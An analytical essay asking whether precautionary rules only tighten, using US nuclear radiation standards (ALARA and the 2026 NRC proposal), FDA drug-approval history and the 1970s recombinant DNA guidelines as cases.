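### What an avoided dose is worth

The NRC puts a price on an avoided dose by multiplying the value of a statistical life by the risk of death per person-rem. The value of a statistical life is the total people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $90 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, that value is $9 million.

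| Year | Official value per person-rem | Where it came from | In 2014 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $1,000 | An interim choice; published estimates ran from $10 to $980 | about $4,400 |
| 1995 | $2,000 | $3 million × 0.00073 = $2,190, rounded | about $3,100 |
| 2022 | $5,200 | $9.0 million × 0.00058 = $5,220, rounded | $5,200 |

The first figure was generous, since it exceeded every estimate the commissioners had. The later increases mostly reflect inflation rather than a ratchet. Consumer prices more than quadrupled between 1975 and 2014, so the official value rose by less than a fifth in real terms over the whole period, and it was lower in the middle. The 2022 increase came about because the value of a statistical life tripled, not because of greater fear of radiation. The risk figure fell, partly because the newer one counts only fatal cancers, while the older one also included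 non-fatal cancers and hereditary harm. As the NRC notes in its 2022 report, the 1975 rule on emissions still contains the original $1,000. Inflation has made that test easier to pass every year.

A fixed price also sets a stopping point, which doesn't move when a plant becomes more profitable. On paper, then, Devanney is wrong to say that ALARA ignores whether benefits exceed costs. But the NRC found in a 1995 report that the $1,000 figure had made little difference to the waste-treatment systems that applicants proposed, because even a figure several times higher would seldom have justified more equipment. NRC staff also used the $1,000 figure to screen ways of limiting severe accidents at the Limerick and Comanche Peak plants, and found no design change necessary.

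The same 1995 report contains evidence for the critics' side. John Baum of Brookhaven National Laboratory collected estimates of what different fields implicitly spent to save a life. The median was $0.26 million in transport safety, $9 million in occupational safety and $15 million in radiation protection, the highest of the eleven fields he examined. The median across all eleven was $2.5 million. The Health Physics Society, the professional body for radiation protection, recommended spending only $40 to $200 per person-rem avoided. So by the mid-1990s the country was probably spending far more to prevent a death from radiation than to prevent one on the roads.

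The extra spending seems to come from the benchmarks that plants set for themselves. A $60,000 shield that would spare each of 20 workers 0.3 rem would avoid 6 person-rem in total. At the official value of $5,200 per person-rem, the avoided dose is worth $31,200, which doesn't justify the shield. At a plant that values a person-rem at $20,000, the same dose is worth $120,000, which easily does. The shield would prevent about 0.0035 expected deaths at either plant, so the second plant would pay about $17 million per death prevented, almost twice the official value of a life.

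A benchmark of $20,000 would not be unusual. The values used at 43 American plants in 2017 ranged from about €4,500 to €36,000 per person-rem. Exelon, then the largest operator, used about €18,000 at the plants that the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations ranked best for radiation protection and €71,000 at those it ranked worst. Eight other plants no longer used a value.

Operators also have commercial reasons for these figures, so the figures alone don't prove that the rule became excessive. A specialist who reaches the annual dose limit cannot do any more radiation work that year, so the plant has to find another one. In 1995 the NRC attributed the higher benchmarks to labour costs of this kind and encouraged operators to keep using them. In 2026 it cited the same gap between official and private benchmarks as a sign of trouble with ALARA. Both explanations may be partly right.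 Nobody has separated the spending that saves on labour from the spending that satisfies inspectors, and the Exelon figures suggest that managers of plants ranked near the bottom also spend to improve their ranking.

### What drove up construction costs

ALARA is only one of the safety rules a nuclear plant must meet. It can lead to thicker shielding, better filters, remote-controlled tools and more planning before each repair. Other rules require the plant to withstand earthquakes, fires and burst pipes, to cool its core when the power fails, and to keep records showing that each weld is sound. These rules are meant to protect people from radiation by preventing accidents, and they would exist without ALARA.

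Critics often confuse ALARA with changes to construction requirements. They often cite the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, which the Tennessee Valley Authority began building in 1970. Requirements changed during construction, crews had to rebuild parts of the plant, and the first reactor did not enter commercial service until 1981, at several times the planned cost. Sequoyah illustrates the delays and costs of changing rules during construction, but it is a poor example of ALARA unless the rebuilt parts were meant to reduce routine doses. Stronger structures and supports generally serve a different purpose.

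Records of total plant costs show when nuclear costs rose but not why. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) combines five decades of American cost records with a detailed model of what each part of a plant design should cost. Later plants of a given design cost more than the first one, the opposite of what happens in most industries. Over half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising labour. The containment building, the shell that holds in radioactivity after an accident, more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that increase. At recent projects, workers installed material up to 13 times more slowly than the industry had expected.

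Brian Potter, who writes about the construction industry, gives regulation a larger share of the blame in a 2023 review for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. He found that labour costs had risen much faster than material costs, and that much of the extra labour came from engineers, supervisors and inspectors, not builders. Rules that changed partway through a project caused much of this increase, because crews had to stop work or redo it.

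Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, has pointed out that costs were climbing and utilities were cancelling orders for years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. This counts against the popular explanation that the accident frightened regulators into ruining the industry. The timing fits Devanney's dates, since ALARA took effect in 1975, but it fits other causes equally well, including high interest rates, slower growth in demand for electricity, and utilities that began building before they had finished their designs.

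Critics of ALARA rightly point out that regulation can raise "soft" costs, which its defenders sometimes treat as unrelated to regulation. If an inspector orders a change and 200 workers wait a month for new drawings, the accounts will show a month of wages and some engineers' fees, with nothing listed under regulation. The share of soft costs therefore puts no upper limit on what regulation cost. But poor management produces the same entries, since workers also stand idle when a contractor orders the wrong pipes. Even a precise estimate of what all regulation cost would not show how much of it was due to ALARA. To work that out, someone would have to identify the features of a plant's design that exist only to lower doses already within the limits.

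The nearest thing to such an estimate comes from Alex Epstein, an advocate of nuclear power. In *To unleash nuclear, the NRC must reject LNT, not just ALARA*, he says that ALARA makes developers spend "tens to hundreds of millions of dollars" per plant on unnecessary features such as excessive shielding. If the figure were $300 million for a $10 billion plant, ALARA would account for 3 percent of the price. That is a lot of money to spend on very small doses, but the plant would still be expensive without it.

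### The proposal to drop ALARA

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to reconsider both LNT and ALARA and to consider "determinate" limits, fixed doses below which no further precautions would apply. Two months later, *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards for Workers and the Public* (Wagner, Kanter and colleagues, 2025), a report from a government laboratory, made a scientific case for change. According to Nuclear News' *INL makes a case for eliminating ALARA and setting higher dose limits* (2025), the report recommends keeping the 5 rem limit for workers, dropping ALARA below it, and later considering a limit of 10 rem. The Energy Department, which runs its own nuclear sites, then stopped using ALARA.

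In its own proposal, published on 1 July 2026, the NRC admits that the test of reasonableness "has gradually become an expectation" that operators will use any available means of reducing a dose, however small the benefit. It also says that operators and officials often applied the standards without "a reasonable stopping point". The agency Devanney accuses has therefore conceded something close to his argument. Unlike him, though, the NRC blames vague wording and fear of enforcement, and nowhere suggests that its staff tried to keep nuclear power as expensive as coal. The admission suited a president who had already called for the change, so it is weaker evidence than it would have been five years earlier.

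The NRC refused to go as far as critics of LNT wanted. E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026) reported in March, citing anonymous sources, that a draft would discontinue the model. The published version keeps a linear relation between dose and risk because the NRC found no alternative that scientists agree on. The NRC rejected determinate limits for cancer for the same reason. It also cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that a threshold, if one exists, is no higher than 1 rem. A limit set at that threshold would be five times stricter than the present limit for workers.

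The NRC would replace ALARA with a "graded approach" that requires particular precautions at particular doses. Operators would still have to train workers who expect more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor those who expect more than 0.5 rem. Below the limit, an operator could decline any measure that cost more than $5,200 per person-rem. The operator could lawfully leave out the shield in the example above and cite that figure to the inspector.

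The proposal would keep the figures for the dose limits unchanged, as the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says, but it would make the limits more flexible. Workers could receive up to twice the annual limit in one year if their five-year average stayed within it. Operators could apply for higher public limits case by case. The level at which a plant must consider reducing its emissions would rise from 0.01 to 0.025 rem a year. The NRC calculates that a person exposed at the new level for 70 years would have a 0.09 percent chance of dying from the radiation, compared with about 0.04 percent at the current level.

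### Why are the savings so small?

The NRC expects the industry to save $9.53 million a year. In *EPN Comments on NRC Radiation Framework* (2026), the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former Environmental Protection Agency staff, puts the total savings, including those of regulators, at about 0.02 percent of the roughly $49 billion that the country spends each year on nuclear electricity and decommissioning. The industry's savings average about $560 a year for each of more than 17,000 licences, many of them held by hospitals and universities.

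If ALARA were still raising the price of nuclear power to that of its rivals, abolishing it should save billions. Even a 10 percent cut in the cost of nuclear electricity would be worth about $4 billion a year, some 400 times the savings the NRC estimates. The NRC's estimate is therefore strong evidence that operators are not about to become much more competitive. It is much weaker evidence about the past, because a plant that installed thick walls in 1978 cannot recover the money if the rule is abolished now. Operators may also keep their existing programmes. Nieh told McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, that he expects no major changes at large existing plants. He expects the gain to come from new, smaller reactors, whose designers could work faster if they knew exactly what the rules required.

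The Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power, tries to count those future plants in *Estimation of Cost Reductions From Risk Informed Radiation Standards*. It puts total savings through 2050 at between $4 billion and $70 billion, or very roughly $160 million to $2.8 billion a year. New construction accounts for between $200 million and $40 billion of the total, depending on how many reactors companies build and how far designers adapt them to looser standards. The wide range reflects how little anyone knows, and the estimates rest partly on expert opinion. Designers may be slow to adapt. Law360's *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos* points out that companies hoping to sell reactors abroad will still face ALARA in other countries and may not want to maintain two designs.

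Epstein argues instead that the NRC has not gone far enough, because the pressure to reduce tiny doses will remain as long as it accepts LNT. America First Policy Institute's *Comments Supporting Replacement of ALARA and Further Review of Radiation Dose Limits* (2026) likewise asks for a review of the dose limits and LNT. This argument has some merit, since a regulator who believes that every dose carries a risk will always have a reason to ask for less. But the $5,200 test shows that LNT does not require endless reductions, because a regulator can accept that a risk exists and still decide that removing it costs too much.

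### Objections from health researchers

Nuclear News interviewed two health physicists, specialists in radiation protection, for *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). Both agree with part of the proposal. Amir Bahadori of Kansas State University approves of ALARA's core idea but says people have "consistently misinterpreted" it. Nicole Martinez of Clemson University, a member of the ICRP, supports a graded approach.

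Bahadori calls the savings "quite small" and thinks they could disappear if workers demanded higher pay for higher doses, or merely came to believe that their jobs were more dangerous. He also thinks the strict emissions rules are useful because they make it easy to answer people who claim that a plant is harming its neighbours. The dollar value of a person-rem leaves out this benefit, which an industry that depends on public consent may find worth paying for.

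Martinez worries most about cumulative doses. The present rules let workers exceed the annual limit in special circumstances, with a lifetime cap and a good deal of paperwork, but no operator has used this provision since it took effect. The new extension would be easier to use, and the NRC sets no lifetime limit on ordinary doses, which it considers impractical to track. Martinez does not see how the NRC can extend the annual limit without considering lifetime exposure. She also fears employers might reward workers for accepting higher doses. She thinks workers should get personal dosimeters at 0.1 rem a year, not 0.5.

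These objections reflect a dispute about the evidence at low doses. Wagner and colleagues say that studies have consistently failed to find statistically significant harm below 10 rem when people receive the dose slowly. Large studies of nuclear workers suggest that slow doses do cause harm, though not decisively. *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure*, an analysis of the British register of radiation workers, estimates that 100 rem raises the rate of death from solid cancers by 24 percent. The comparable figures are 33 percent for an international group of nuclear workers and 29 percent for bomb survivors. These estimates are similar even though the survivors received their doses in an instant and the workers received theirs over many years. But the British estimate is imprecise, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 48 percent.

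Below 10 rem the evidence is thinner. *A restatement of the natural science evidence base concerning the health effects* of low-level radiation reports that the risk among international workers with such doses is consistent with the survivors' risk, again with wide margins. The two sides are partly arguing about different questions. A study too small to detect an effect will find nothing significant even if LNT is right, so the lack of a significant result is not evidence of a threshold. These studies also don't prove that 0.1 rem does any harm. Bahadori complains that the NRC kept the linear model without acknowledging key studies that support it.

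### Did the rules ratchet?

The NRC did not lower its dose limit for workers. In 1990 the ICRP recommended an average of 2 rem a year, but the NRC declined to adopt that limit when it rewrote its standards in 1991. In 2012 NRC staff asked to start work on a lower limit, and the commissioners refused. The NRC sought comment on a wider revision in 2014. Most responses opposed it, many doubting that the benefits were worth the cost, and the NRC dropped it in 2016. The limit for the public did fall in 1991, from 0.5 to 0.1 rem a year, on the ICRP's advice. The official dollar value of an avoided dose barely rose in real terms. By the published figures alone, American radiation rules were fairly stable for decades.

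Under ALARA, practice below the dose limits became stricter. The NRC's account and the benchmarks that plants use both support this, but neither provides a dated series showing how much stricter it became or when. According to the NRC, operators adopted measures because they were available, not because of new evidence. Later studies of workers may justify keeping a linear model, but not spending without regard to the size of the dose. ALARA therefore passes the first two parts of the test for a ratchet, but only in practice and to an unknown degree.

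ALARA lasted 50 years. The NRC defended it as recently as 2021, when it rejected petitions to abandon both ALARA and LNT and explained that operators need only take reasonable measures, not reach the lowest possible dose. No scientific discovery accounts for the change of course since, so a safety rule can evidently shrink, as well as grow, without matching evidence. The president, who wanted to quadruple nuclear generation to meet electricity demand driven partly by data centres, ordered a review. The NRC itself lists competition in artificial intelligence among the reasons for urgency. *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects that AI companies' demand for power has put regulators under pressure to drop LNT and ALARA without a well-tested replacement.

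The Energy Department has completed the reversal, but the NRC has not. In late August, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) still described a plan, and the NRC had not issued a final rule when comments closed on 31 August 2026. A final rule would remove the legal duty, but operators could keep spending $20,000 or more to avoid a person-rem as long as the industry keeps ranking its plants by worker dose.

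## Did drug approval only ever get stricter?

American drug approval supports critics of precaution up to about 1970, but much less afterwards. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe, and the number of new drugs fell by more than half. From the 1970s, and especially after 1992, the FDA approved drugs faster and accepted less evidence for many of them. In February 2026 its leaders announced that one major trial would normally be enough, instead of the traditional two.

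### The 1962 amendments

Under a 1938 law, a company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. If officials did not reject the application within 60 days, the company could sell the drug. The company did not have to prove that the drug worked, though officials considered effectiveness when judging the safety of lifesaving drugs such as insulin. Companies could also give unapproved drugs to doctors for research, with almost no government supervision.

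Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept it off the American market because she thought the tests were inadequate. But *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman 1977) reports that 1,200 American doctors had already received over 2.5 million "experimental" tablets. About 20,000 patients took the drug, including 624 whom doctors reported as pregnant, and ten babies had deformities as a result. Doctors had no legal duty to tell these patients that the drug was experimental.

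Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments in October 1962. Companies had to give the FDA "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", which officials generally took to mean at least two trials. They also had to submit their plans before testing a drug on people and get the subjects' consent. The amendments ended the 60-day rule, which had let a drug reach the market if officials missed the deadline.

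Drug applications became far longer. Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938, 430 for another in 1958, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968. Critics attribute this growth to the 1962 amendments, but Congress passed them only that October, so they probably explain little of the increase between 1958 and 1962.

### Peltzman's estimate

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known attack on the amendments, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, in 1973. He counted new chemical entities, drugs with an active ingredient nobody had sold before. Companies introduced about 42 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

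Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to forecast how many new drugs would have been introduced after 1962 without the amendments. In his model, companies respond after a delay to growth in demand, which he measured by such things as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. He attributed the whole gap between the forecast and the actual number to the amendments.

Losing those drugs would not matter if they were useless, so Peltzman also looked for signs that doctors had been buying bad drugs. If advertising had misled them, demand for a new drug should have dropped as they gained experience with it. He compared demand soon after launch with demand four years later and found little difference. Expert ratings also suggested that fewer than 10 percent of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. He concluded that the amendments saved consumers about $100 million a year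 on useless drugs but cost them $350 million to $450 million through lost innovation, poorer information and weaker competition.

In a later review, the FDA had dealt with 3,443 products approved between 1938 and 1962 by 1984, and had found 1,051 of them ineffective. This is hard to compare with Peltzman's result, because the review included many combinations of existing ingredients, while his test covered new ingredients. Still, the review suggests that doctors had been prescribing more ineffective medicine than he supposed.

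A simpler problem with his estimate of lost innovation is that it adjusts only for demand, and so attributes the effects of every other change after 1962 to the amendments. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) lists several other possible causes. Chemists may already have made the easiest discoveries. Better toxicology may have led companies to run expensive tests for their own protection. Thalidomide itself also frightened doctors and manufacturers, and the economist Stanley Lebergott thought that even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing", this fear would have reduced the number of new drugs.

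### Comparisons with Britain

Grabowski and his co-authors used Britain as a comparison to separate the effect of the amendments from these other causes. British scientists worked with the same chemistry and toxicology, and thalidomide had harmed British babies directly, but Britain did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971.

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and about a third in Britain. If causes common to both countries cut research productivity to a third, American regulation accounts for the further halving in the United States. In more careful versions of this calculation, regulation raised the average cost of a new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase.

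Grabowski and colleagues had British data for only two years before 1962, so their starting point is uncertain. But their method probably understates the effect of the amendments, because it treats the whole British decline as unrelated to regulation. Britain introduced its own safety reviews in 1963, and British companies that wanted to sell in America had to satisfy the FDA. British productivity fell by more than half soon after the 1971 rules, while American productivity fell by about a quarter. So Peltzman was probably right that the amendments greatly reduced innovation, but wrong to attribute the whole fall to them.

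The amendments affected who did research as well as how much it cost. Grabowski and Vernon (1977), in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies. The average approval time for a new drug also rose, on admittedly crude figures, from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967.

The pharmacologist William Wardell called attention to a gap between the drugs available to British and American patients, which became known as the "drug lag". He compared the drugs introduced in the two countries from 1962 to 1971, reviewed the medical evidence on them and surveyed doctors. Britain had more of the new drugs, and its doctors thought them important. He concluded that America had lost more from caution than it had gained.

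Drug approval began to loosen about a decade after 1962, with no change in the law. The FDA had approved no new drugs for heart disease between 1968 and 1972, which several of its staff blamed on one official who distrusted anything a drug company told him. In 1973, FDA officials told a Senate committee that Americans were not missing any valuable treatment, but the head of the agency's Bureau of Drugs withdrew that claim in 1974. By then, FDA managers had started to remove bottlenecks, and Wardell told Congress that year that the agency had "improved markedly" in two and a half years.

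Members of Congress held hearings to attack the managers for this. The FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that no hearing in the agency's history had investigated a failure to approve a drug. But caution sometimes prevented harm. Wardell's side cited practolol, a heart drug that suited some patients with asthma, among the missing drugs. British doctors later found that it could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975.

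### The "cautious regulator"

*Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, a 2012 paper by the analyst Jack Scannell and three co-authors, tried to explain a much longer decline. They found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. In a later chapter for the OECD, Scannell puts the total fall at roughly a hundredfold by 2010. He warns that samples of well-known companies can exaggerate the decline, because researchers tend to study companies just after a success, when their luck is unlikely to last. But many other measures also show falling productivity.

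One cause that Scannell and his co-authors propose is the "cautious regulator" problem, in which regulators tighten requirements after each drug disaster or industry scandal and rarely relax them, even where they could do so at little risk. The paper's example is the Ames test, which checks whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria. Scannell and his co-authors suspect that the test now adds little to safety but still eliminates some promising drugs. This is the accumulation of rules described earlier, with the added claim that regulators keep tests after better ones have made them unnecessary.

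"Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency" also offers three explanations that do not involve regulators. The first, which it calls "better than the Beatles", is that every new drug must compete with all the old ones, which become very cheap when their patents expire. An ulcer drug that would have been a success in 1970 may be worthless today because patients already have a good one. The second is that companies add staff and money to research in the hope of beating their rivals, without checking whether the spending helps. The third is that companies may have put too much faith in screening millions of chemicals against a single biological target, when older methods that tested fewer chemicals on whole animals found more useful drugs.

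The timing suggests that regulation was not the main cause. Productivity was already falling in the 1950s, before the amendments, and kept falling after 1992, when approval became easier. Scannell and his co-authors do not say how much of the decline each cause explains. A 2020 follow-up, *Breaking Eroom's Law*, found that the decline had stopped around 2010.

### AIDS and the faster routes

With the AIDS epidemic, campaigners for faster drug approval could for the first time point to a large group of identifiable people who were dying while they waited. In October 1988 the activist group ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand access to experimental drugs. The FDA had already allowed some seriously ill patients to take drugs before approval, and that year it adopted special procedures for life-threatening diseases.

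In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval. A drug for a serious disease can qualify if it improves a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory result or other early sign that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For example, a trial might measure whether an HIV drug raises the number of immune cells in the blood, which takes months, instead of whether patients live longer, which takes years. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw approval if those trials fail.

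Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act the same year. Companies pay a fee with each application. The FDA uses the money to hire reviewers and promises to meet deadlines. This speeds up decisions without lowering the standard of proof. Later laws added a "fast track" in 1997 and a "breakthrough therapy" route in 2012 for drugs with unusually good early results.

The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to a 2002 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. The 1993 figure is similar to the plateau of the late 1960s, which suggests that the typical wait had changed little for about 25 years, though the two studies measured it differently.

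### Did speed cost safety?

The same auditors found that companies had withdrawn for safety reasons 3.1 percent of the new drugs approved in the eight years before user fees and 3.5 percent of those approved in the eight years after. With so few withdrawals, the difference could easily be due to chance.

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access to drugs under the user-fee laws saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even when they blamed the laws for all the harm done by drugs that companies later withdrew, they estimated a loss of at most about 56,000 years.

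Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times more likely to cause later safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, and the estimates were very uncertain. If the finding is right, it is a stronger argument against rigid deadlines than against fast reviews, because an agency with enough reviewers can be both quick and careful.

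With accelerated approval, the risk is instead that patients take drugs that do not help them. In a 2024 study, Ian Liu and colleagues followed 46 cancer drug uses that the FDA had approved by this route between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, further trials had shown a clinical benefit for only 20 of them. Surrogate endpoints have also spread well beyond accelerated approval. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (2026) describes a study showing that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over two decades were regular approvals for additional uses, based on surrogate endpoints.

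### Too strict for some diseases, too lax for others

The FDA normally accepts a trial result only if a useless drug would have had at most a 2.5 percent chance of producing it by luck. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) argues that this threshold should depend on the disease. For a trial of a given size, reducing the chance of approving a drug that does not work increases the chance of rejecting one that does.

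Suppose companies test 100 drugs that work and 100 that do not, in trials large enough to give each working drug an 80 percent chance of passing at the FDA's usual threshold. The FDA would approve about 80 working drugs and two or three useless ones. If it loosened the threshold so that each useless drug had a 27.9 percent chance of passing, it would approve about 99 working drugs and 28 useless ones from trials of the same size.

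Whether a looser approval threshold is an improvement depends on the disease. If the disease is usually fatal and has no treatment, rejecting a good drug might do 10 units of harm and approving a useless one only 1 unit. The usual threshold would cause about 203 units of harm and the looser one about 41. For a mild disease, the harms might be the other way round, because healthy people would suffer side effects for nothing. The usual threshold would then cause 45 units of harm and the looser one about 280.

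The economists estimated these harms from national data on the burden of each disease, and counted harm to people in the trial as well as to later patients. An earlier version of the study, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), put the best threshold at 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer, 16.6 percent for cirrhosis and 1.2 percent for prostate cancer. The 2019 version gives 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. By these estimates, the FDA is far too strict about some diseases and slightly too lax about others. The faster routes do not solve this, because the FDA's descriptions of them mention no change in the threshold.

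These figures shouldn't be taken too literally, because a threshold of 27.9 percent would let through more than one in four ineffective drugs, which might tempt companies to test drugs with little promise. But the study shows why "too cautious" is a poor description of a regulator that applies one standard to every disease.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Prasad and Makary (2026), then two of the FDA's most senior officials, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one well-designed trial plus confirmatory evidence would normally be enough for approval. Confirmatory evidence can include lab studies of how the drug works, results from similar drugs, or data from routine care. They say that a second trial made more sense when scientists understood less biology, and that a major trial may cost $30 million to $150 million. The FDA can still demand another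 trial if the drug's mechanism is unclear or the first trial measured only a surrogate outcome.

They present the statistical case against their own policy fairly. A useless drug passes one trial 250 times in 10,000 and two trials only about 6 times, so dropping the second trial makes it about 40 times more likely to pass by luck. The confirmatory evidence has to compensate for that added risk. It clearly did for imatinib, a leukaemia drug whose effect shows up in national death rates. It might not have for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that seemed to slow decline slightly in one large trial and failed in an almost identical one. On the other hand, requiring two trials at 2.5 percent each sets a combined threshold of about 0.06 percent, which is stricter than Isakov and her co-authors recommend even for prostate cancer.

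The change is smaller than it sounds, because the new default partly recognised what the FDA was already doing. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* points out that the law has not required two trials since 1997, when Congress allowed approval on one trial and confirmatory evidence. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined every new drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, since 2017, approvals had most often rested on one supporting study.

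Other changes made approval easier. In January 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which let researchers combine a trial's results with earlier evidence. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) notes that the agency had offered similar guidance for medical devices since 2010. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes draft guidance the FDA published in February on a "plausible mechanism" route for treatments designed for individual patients. Such treatments may have too few patients for an ordinary trial.

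But the FDA did not become more lenient about everything. AJMC contrasts the new standard for drugs with closer scrutiny of vaccines, and BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* quotes a critic who finds the policy inconsistent with recent rejections in which the FDA asked for more evidence. In November 2026, RAPS's *This Week* reported that the FDA had shelved a programme of vouchers for very fast reviews that began in 2025. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency had more than 1,000 vacancies that month after a mass departure of staff in 2025. A shortage of reviewers can delay drugs even when the rules are looser.

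### Growth, evidence and reversal

| Year | Main change | Direction | What preceded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | Proof of safety before sale | Stricter | A poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937 |
| 1962 | Proof of effectiveness; control of human testing | Stricter | Thalidomide, and Senate hearings on the drug industry |
| 1970–74 | FDA managers remove bottlenecks | Looser | Complaints about the drug lag |
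| 1992 | Accelerated approval; user fees | Looser and faster | The AIDS epidemic |
| 1997 | One trial allowed; fast track | Looser and faster | Pressure for quicker approval |
| 2007 | FDA can order new studies and warnings after approval | Stricter | Heart attacks linked to the painkiller Vioxx |
| 2022 | FDA can require confirmatory trials to begin before accelerated approval | Stricter | Late trials and the dispute over aducanumab |
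| 2026 | One trial becomes the default | Looser | Long use of single trials, especially for cancer |

The 1962 amendments clearly pass the growth part of the test, but some of their provisions had better evidence behind them than others. Thalidomide had exposed careless human testing, which justified the new controls on experiments. It did not justify requiring proof of effectiveness, because the drug worked as a sedative and the FDA had kept it off the market under the old law. The Senate hearings had produced complaints about useless drugs, but the systematic review came later. Congress therefore seems to have required proof of effectiveness before it had good evidence that ineffective drugs were a problem, though the later evidence supported its decision.

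The requirement to prove effectiveness is still law after 64 years, but Congress and the FDA have repeatedly reduced the evidence needed to meet it and the time a decision takes. This refutes the claim that precautionary rules never loosen. There is better support for the weaker claim that governments loosen rules less readily than they tighten them. Congress passed the 1962 amendments less than three months after the Washington Post told Kelsey's story, but took 30 years to pass a major law to speed up reviews, and did so only during an epidemic.

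The looser rules also have a weaker legal basis than the requirement they soften. User fees expire every five years unless Congress renews them. Prasad and Makary announced the one-trial default in a medical journal, not a regulation, and both have since left their posts. Bascom and Cooper (2026) reported in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* on 1 December that the FDA was about to get its second acting commissioner since Makary resigned in May. A later commissioner could go back to asking for two trials without consulting Congress.

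## How often are precautionary rules relaxed?

Nuclear power and drug approval became famous because their rules grew, and generalizing from such cases can make ratchets seem more common than they are. Suppose a country has 1,000 precautionary rules, of which 100 are ratchets. If half of the ratchets become famous but only one in twenty of the other rules does, there will be 50 famous ratchets and 45 other famous rules. Someone who knew only the famous rules would think that more than half of all precautionary rules were ratchets, when the true share is a tenth.

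Even the famous cases include some loosening, such as faster drug approval and the proposal to drop ALARA. Early rules on genetic engineering loosened much sooner. They are also a famous case, often cited as a success for cautious scientists, so they prove only that a strict precautionary rule can be relaxed, not how often that happens. But the records show fairly clearly how these rules were relaxed.

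### The recombinant DNA guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA with enzymes and splice pieces from different organisms into what they called recombinant DNA. Many grew it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and put the result into *E. coli*. In 1971 a biologist at another laboratory telephoned to object, and Berg postponed putting the DNA into the bacteria.

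In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in a cell. It also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research, to appoint an advisory committee and write guidelines. No recombinant organism had hurt anyone, but the committee wanted scientists to wait until they had "better evaluated" the hazards or found ways to contain them (Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991).

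The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume. Specialists in plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria exchange, proposed an elaborate classification of experiments by risk. Most of the virus specialists thought that existing safety rules for cancer viruses would be enough. The biologist Sydney Brenner promoted "biological containment", the use of microbes too feeble to survive outside a laboratory. Then a panel of lawyers described how an injured laboratory worker might sue. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to agree.

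On the last morning of the 1975 Asilomar conference, the participants voted overwhelmingly to resume recombinant DNA research with safeguards. Only four or five opposed the full statement, among them James Watson, who had helped draft the 1974 appeal to pause some of that research. Joshua Lederberg, another opponent, had warned that the recommendations might turn into legislation. The new NIH committee adopted the statement the next day as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

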